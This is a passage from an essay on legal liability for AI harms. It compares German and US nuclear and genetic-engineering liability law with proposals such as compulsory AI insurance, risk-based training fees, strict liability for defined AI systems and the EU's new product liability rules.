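In this scheme, compulsory insurance is also meant to counter developers' overconfidence. The developers who get furthest ahead may be the ones who most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay now for a remote loss that they discount. Trout also expects insurers to act as a kind of regulator. Catastrophes are too rare for insurers to set prices from past claims, so they would have to study how accidents happen and inspect the companies they insure.

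The evidence for this comes from the United States. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers reactor operators' liability to the public, sends engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations. The industry also has its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which a mutual insurer requires its members to join. When a utility once ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. But engineers understood the main ways nuclear plants fail, and insurers of frontier AI would first have to develop similar knowledge about AI systems.

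The proposal is based on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US statute on nuclear liability, rather than on German law or the Paris Convention. Later papers draw on the same Act. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats civilian nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes copying the Act's layers of cover: about $500 million from insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear industry collectively, and government backing above that. In return for its backing, the government could demand better security, more transparency or a contribution from developers.

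*Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest surplus. But no American accident has come close to reaching the government's layer, so the surplus doesn't show what a catastrophe would cost. Victims also have no automatic claim to that layer, because the Act leaves Congress to decide what to do once the industry's money runs out.

A proposal based on the American Price-Anderson Act would cap the developer's liability, whereas one based on § 31 AtG would leave liability unlimited and cap only the compulsory cover. The German operators' mutual guarantee resembles the American industry layer, and both depend on the other companies staying solvent after one of them has an accident. AI developers might not stay solvent, because they are few and use similar methods, so a single disaster could destroy the value of all of them.

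Trout's proposal also differs from nuclear law in who pays. Nuclear law channels liability to the operator and protects the reactor's builder, whose counterpart in AI is the developer. Trout makes the developer liable because it can do most to prevent harm and because users have less control as models become more autonomous. A developer that runs a model on its own servers is largely both builder and operator. But if it publishes the model for anyone to download, following the nuclear precedent would make the person running it liable, and that person may have no money.

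*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which also draws on state-backed nuclear cover, predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity needs. An AI-assisted fraud that drains thousands of bank accounts over a year has a less clear starting point than a nuclear incident at a particular installation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes the related objection that insurance builds on tort law and so works poorly where harm is diffuse, slow to appear or impossible to trace to a liable party.

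### When the money runs out or nobody is liable

Unlimited liability compensates victims only as far as the liable company can pay. If a German reactor accident had caused €100 billion of damage, the operator's cover would have paid €2.5 billion, and the federal indemnity would have added nothing because the cover had already reached the indemnity's limit. If the operator had another €10 billion, victims would have received 12.5 cents per euro of damage, less than under the €85 million caps in the €400 million example. Any further help would have depended on Parliament. Compensation from an AI developer would also be limited by what it could pay, however extensive its legal liability.

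Section 34 AtG also requires the government to indemnify an operator only for damages the operator is liable to pay. A similar rule for AI would not help the victims of a system that nobody can identify, because there would be no liable operator to indemnify.

Section 38 AtG lets people who suffer nuclear damage in Germany claim compensation directly from the federal government, up to €2.5 billion, in certain cases where foreign law gives them no adequate claim or where suing in the country of origin would be hopeless. The government used it after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. A similar rule could help people who are harmed by a foreign AI developer and cannot get compensation through the courts. They would still have to show that AI caused the damage, and taxpayers would pay unless the state had already collected money from developers.

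*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that every developer above a certain level of computing power pay the government an upfront fee for each training run, in return for a state indemnity. The fee would rise with the estimated risk. Price-Anderson's indemnity fees, by contrast, depended on a reactor's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower them by running the plant more safely.

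The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. It would reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In theory, honesty is the best strategy as long as most others are honest. Developers would still gain from understating the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee, ensuring that a large majority of respondents are independent experts, and fining collusion. The fees would help fund safety research, and projects that several developers support would receive larger public subsidies.

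Trout offers this as an alternative to the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's proposal that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm of a kind correlated with uninsurable risks. Trout objects that such warning cases may be hard to find, that courts would estimate the correlation inconsistently, and that developers might respond by hiring better lawyers. A fee can be charged before any accident happens, but it depends entirely on the estimates behind it, and Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that a badly designed state guarantee creates severe moral hazard, because developers take risks at public expense if the fee is too low.

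If an AI catastrophe destroyed the state or killed most people, no indemnity could compensate the victims. Trout concedes that governments are as unable to pay as companies are. The fee would then work only as a tax on dangerous training runs, and would protect people only if it led developers to make those runs safer or abandon them.

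## The case for and against strict AI liability on these models

Liability also affects how companies behave before an accident, and one German argument for holding AI companies strictly liable is based on this effect. Zech developed the argument in 2013 for new technologies in general and applied it to AI in 2020.

### Patents for the profits, strict liability for the harm

Patent law lets inventors keep the profits from a new technology for a time, but no general rule assigns its risks. In the 2013 article, Zech argues that fault-based liability cannot fill this gap. It does not cover dangers that nobody had discovered, and a company that has met every known duty gains nothing under it by making its technology safer. Strict liability makes the company pay for all the harm, which gives it a reason to study the danger and build in safety from the start.

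Zech also applies the principle that whoever profits from a danger should bear its losses. The novelty that gives a company its advantage over competitors also makes the risks hard to assess. Critics had objected that competition may wipe out the profit and leave the innovator with only the liability. Zech replies that patents and copyright keep imitators away, but accepts that they do not stop a rival with a different technology. Profit and risk therefore match only roughly.

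The legislature would still have to describe dangers it does not yet know about. Zech considers a general clause on "particular dangers" too vague for companies to plan by. A rule limited to dangerous objects or large amounts of energy would miss technologies such as genetic engineering. Zech therefore bases liability on novelty. If a novel technology kills or injures someone or damages their property, its commercial user has to pay. The liability ends 20 years after the technology first became known to the public.

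The commercial user is the company that applies the technology in its business or licenses it to others. Consumers are exempt. So are researchers who only develop the technology, because Zech does not want to impose liability on science. The 20-year period matches the maximum term of a patent, but the rule applies whether or not the technology is patented. Because the period starts only when the technology becomes public, companies have a reason to publish their inventions.

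Zech's own example of the electronic cigarette shows the limits of the rule. The patent application appeared in early 2006, so strict liability would have ended in early 2026, too soon to cover a user who develops lung disease in 2030. The rule also contains no presumption of causation. Zech accepts that it does not solve slow, distant or diffuse harm. He leaves that problem to later legislation so that companies have a rule they can apply with certainty.

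Zech relies more on the GenTG than on the other two German statutes, because scientific doubt led to § 32 and the section attaches liability to activities as well as facilities. Zech cites § 1 UmweltHG and § 25 AtG only as further rules that cover development risks.

The 2013 rule would be awkward to apply to AI. The transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, became public in 2017, so liability for it would end in 2037. Liability for a training method published in 2024 would end in 2044. If a model that used both caused harm in 2040, the parties would have to argue about whether the transformer or the training method caused the harm. Zech also defines a technology as instructions for achieving a causally foreseeable result, a phrase from patent law. The maker of a learning system could argue that nobody can foresee its results in this way.

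### Strict liability for defined AI systems

In 2020, Zech proposed strict liability for "certain, clearly defined digital systems", which avoids the dispute over what is new. He treats these systems as tools and sees no need to give them legal personality. Learning systems can behave in ways their programmers did not foresee, and in robots this behaviour can cause physical injury without any human action in between. Self-driving cars also shift some influence over accidents from the driver to the programmer. In a learning system, some of the programmer's influence passes to whoever trains it, who is sometimes the operator.

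Fault-based liability also gives potential victims a reason to protect themselves, since they bear any loss that is nobody's fault. Zech points out that this incentive makes little sense when people do not understand a system or cannot avoid it in everyday life. The law would then promote the technology at their expense, as it may have done in the early industrial period.

An operator could escape strict liability by running a risky system through a subsidiary with very little capital and letting the subsidiary go bankrupt after an accident. For frequent, small losses, Zech suggests compulsory liability insurance like that for car owners. The alternative is financial cover modelled on § 19 UmweltHG and § 36 GenTG, which he cites in the 2020 article. Both provisions still lack the ordinances they depend on, so an AI law would do better to set the amount of cover and the starting date itself.

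In the long term, Zech would consider replacing liability with a statutory AI accident insurance. Its model is Germany's workplace accident insurance, which is funded by employers and run by industry bodies called *Berufsgenossenschaften*. In 2013, Zech had objected that insuring victims removes the incentive for those who might cause harm to take care. To restore that incentive, the 2020 proposal would require manufacturers and professional operators to pay contributions according to the risk class of their systems, with surcharges for certain kinds of misconduct. The insurer could also recover money from a company that had broken its duties, and would be better able than an injured individual to prove the breach in court.

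But to set the risk classes, a public body would have to make the estimate of danger that strict liability leaves to companies. It would learn from the claims it handled, so the idea is more convincing for common accidents than for rare ones.

### Does strict liability deter innovation?

Zech regards deterrence as the most important objection. Suppose a company expects to earn €5 million from a fleet of delivery robots before paying damages. If the robots will probably cause €1 million of harm, the company can pay for it and still profit. If they will probably cause €6 million of harm, strict liability makes the business unprofitable, and the public is better off without it.

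Without strict liability, a government that knows too little to regulate the robots might ban them. Zech also expects people to accept a new technology more readily if they know they will receive compensation. He would set clear conditions for liability and cap it to limit unnecessary deterrence.

This reply is strongest when the company receives most of the benefit. A hospital that uses AI to detect tumours may save many lives without earning much from it. If the hospital has to pay for every injury the system causes, it may stop using a system that does more good than harm. Strict liability for medical AI may therefore need support from insurance or public money, while the argument for holding a delivery company strictly liable is simpler.

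Koziol and Zech answer the objection about unknown risks by arguing that novelty is itself a warning. This argument fits AI well, because a company that uses a learning system knows that the system's behaviour may change. Zech added in 2020 that ignorance of a risk is a matter of degree.

### Leaving the problem to the courts

Gerhard Wagner, a private-law scholar at Humboldt University in Berlin, argued in 2020 that general tort law is technology-neutral and that courts can adapt it to digital systems. § 823 of the Civil Code does not mention cars or computers, yet judges have developed detailed duties for the makers of both. Courts can do the same for AI without waiting for Parliament to define it. Wagner does not oppose strict liability as such. Zech cites a 1999 article by Wagner for the point that strict liability makes use of what private companies know about risk.

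Zech agrees that courts should act first, by adjusting duties of care and the burden of proof. But judges may view a risk more harshly after seeing the damage, and companies cannot tell what their duties are until courts have decided enough cases. If judges raise the duties so far as to create strict liability in effect, they make a choice that belongs to Parliament.

The German Jurists' Forum (Deutscher Juristentag), a law reform congress, debated the question in Bonn in September 2022. Zech wrote the expert opinion for its civil law division, and Wagner chaired the debate. According to Koster (2022), the division recommended that courts develop the manufacturer's liability under § 823. If an autonomous digital system causes harm, the court should presume that the system was defective and that the manufacturer breached its duty. Once a defect is established, the court should also presume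 that it caused the injury. The manufacturer could rebut both presumptions.

If a delivery robot knocked over a pedestrian, this recommendation would require her to prove only that the robot injured her, and the manufacturer would have to prove that the robot was not defective. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would be liable even if it proved this. The difference may be small in practice, because it is hard to prove that a learning system had no defect. The division also asked the EU to state that product liability applies to software and to include development risks for digital products. Wagner called the resolutions "astonishingly progressive" by the Forum's standards.

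Koster lists no resolution in favour of strict operator liability and, in describing the debate, mentions only one German provision, § 823. The Forum therefore followed Zech's short-term proposal for the courts and went beyond current product liability on development risks, but it did not adopt the 1990 statutes as a model.

German public authorities have been more cautious. The Bayerischer Landtag's *Zivilrechtliche Haftung* (2022), a resolution of the Bavarian parliament on an EU consultation, rejected general strict liability for every use of AI as unnecessary. This is compatible with Zech's position, since he wants strict liability only for defined systems. The Justizministerkonferenz's *Bericht der Länderarbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ zum Themenkomplex „Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz“* (2023), a report by a working group of the German states, went further and saw no need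 for new strict liability for either manufacturers or operators. The state justice ministers took note of the report with approval in May 2023.

### Manufacturer or operator?

The German statutes make the operator liable because it controls the plant or laboratory. With AI, someone else may have that control. Wagner would place the main responsibility on manufacturers. The owner of a self-driving car can decide when to use it but cannot rewrite its software, whereas the manufacturer can improve every car of that type at once. Wagner later criticised the European Parliament's plans because they concentrated on operators.

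Zech lists Gerald Spindler, who taught law at Göttingen, among the writers who favour strict liability for manufacturers, and lists a similar number who would impose it on operators or users. Zech also cites Spindler on the false incentives that can arise when liability does not reach the responsible party in a network.

Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, considers strict liability suitable for AI systems that threaten life, health or property, such as large machines moving among people. She does not think it suits harm such as discrimination, because a court first needs a standard for deciding whether the system's decision was wrong. If a lender's system refuses somebody a loan, the refusal alone does not show that the lender owes damages. The 1990 statutes fit this distinction, since both require injury to a person or damage to a thing.

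In a 2020 article, Zech does not settle on one liable party. He treats manufacturers and professional operators as the groups that know enough to influence the risk, and expects contracts between them to pass on the incentives. An operator who is strictly liable for a robot, for example, will pay more for a safe one or demand compensation from the manufacturer when the robot fails. This works less well if the manufacturer is much more powerful and can exclude its liability by contract.

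### Strict operator liability in EU policy

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission that included Wendehorst published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. It recommended strict liability for technologies that operate in non-private environments and can typically cause significant harm. Its main examples were vehicles and drones. Liability would fall on the operator, defined as the person who both controls the risk and benefits from the operation.

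The group recognised that two operators may share control of a system. A "frontend" operator decides when and where to use it, while a "backend" operator continuously shapes how it works and provides ongoing support. The one with more control over the risk would be strictly liable. If a company runs a fleet of drones that its supplier constantly updates and guides, the supplier could be the liable operator. The group also wanted manufacturers to lose the development-risk defence.

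The European Parliament turned the idea of operator liability into a draft regulation on 20 October 2020. The German member Axel Voss led the work. Operators of high-risk AI systems listed in an annex would have been strictly liable, with force majeure as their only defence. Operators of other AI systems would have been liable unless they could prove they were not at fault. The table compares the rules for high-risk systems with the German statutes.

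| Rule | Who is strictly liable | Cap for one incident | Financial cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's 2020 draft | Operator of a listed AI system | €2 million for death and injury, €1 million for property damage and some economic loss | Compulsory insurance matching the caps |
| GenTG | Operator | €85 million in total | Depends on an ordinance, apparently never issued |
| UmweltHG | Owner of a listed installation | €85 million for death and injury, €85 million for property damage | Depends on an ordinance, apparently never issued |
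| AtG | Operator of a nuclear installation | None, with exceptions | Up to €2.5 billion |

The draft resembles the UmweltHG in its list of covered systems and its exception for force majeure, but its caps are far lower. In an accident with €400 million in personal injury claims, a victim claiming €200,000 would have received €1,000 from the operator, compared with €42,500 under either of the 1990 statutes. Victims could still have sued a manufacturer for a defective product.

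Parliament's amounts look low even for ordinary accidents, since lifelong care for one badly injured person can cost more than €2 million. The German Road Traffic Act allows up to €10 million for death and injury in an accident caused by an automated driving function. But Parliament's draft required insurance in the regulation itself, so the requirement did not depend on a later ordinance.

The Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, that would have kept fault-based liability. In July 2025, Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study its legal affairs committee requested from the Italian lawyer Andrea Bertolini. The study again recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single responsible operator. Bertolini argues that common rules would prevent each member state from developing its own. Making one operator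 liable resembles the channelling of claims in nuclear law, but Bertolini's main reasons are legal certainty, efficiency and harmonisation.

### The new Product Liability Act

For now, the EU has chosen to extend manufacturers' liability for defective products. Wagner (2023), in *Produkthaftung für das digitale Zeitalter*, called the Commission's two drafts of 2022 a "Paukenschlag" (bombshell) and considered the product liability draft much more far-reaching than the other. Germany's new Product Liability Act, due to apply from 9 December 2026, implements the directive that resulted from that draft.

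The new rules cover software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. They exclude free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity. Victims can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone, or for damage to property used only for business. If a defective AI system wrecked a factory's machines, the owner would have to rely on a contract or on § 823.

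A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise from later updates or from the system's continued learning, as long as it keeps control of the product. A hospital or delivery company that uses an AI system is not liable under these rules unless it substantially modifies the system and so becomes its manufacturer.

The victim must still establish a defect, although the presumptions in the directive help. If an AI system injures someone despite being as safe as the public is entitled to expect, the manufacturer does not have to pay. The directive also keeps the development-risk defence as the default, against the advice of the expert group and the Jurists' Forum. Strict liability on the model of § 32 GenTG would cover both injuries without a defect and those caused by development risks.

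The old German Act capped liability for personal injury caused by one product, or by identical products with the same defect, at €85 million. The new directive no longer allows member states to set such a cap for the products it covers. If a defective AI system causes €400 million of personal injury, the manufacturer will owe the whole amount. A laboratory whose modified organism causes the same harm will still owe only €85 million under § 32 GenTG, unless the victims can prove fault.
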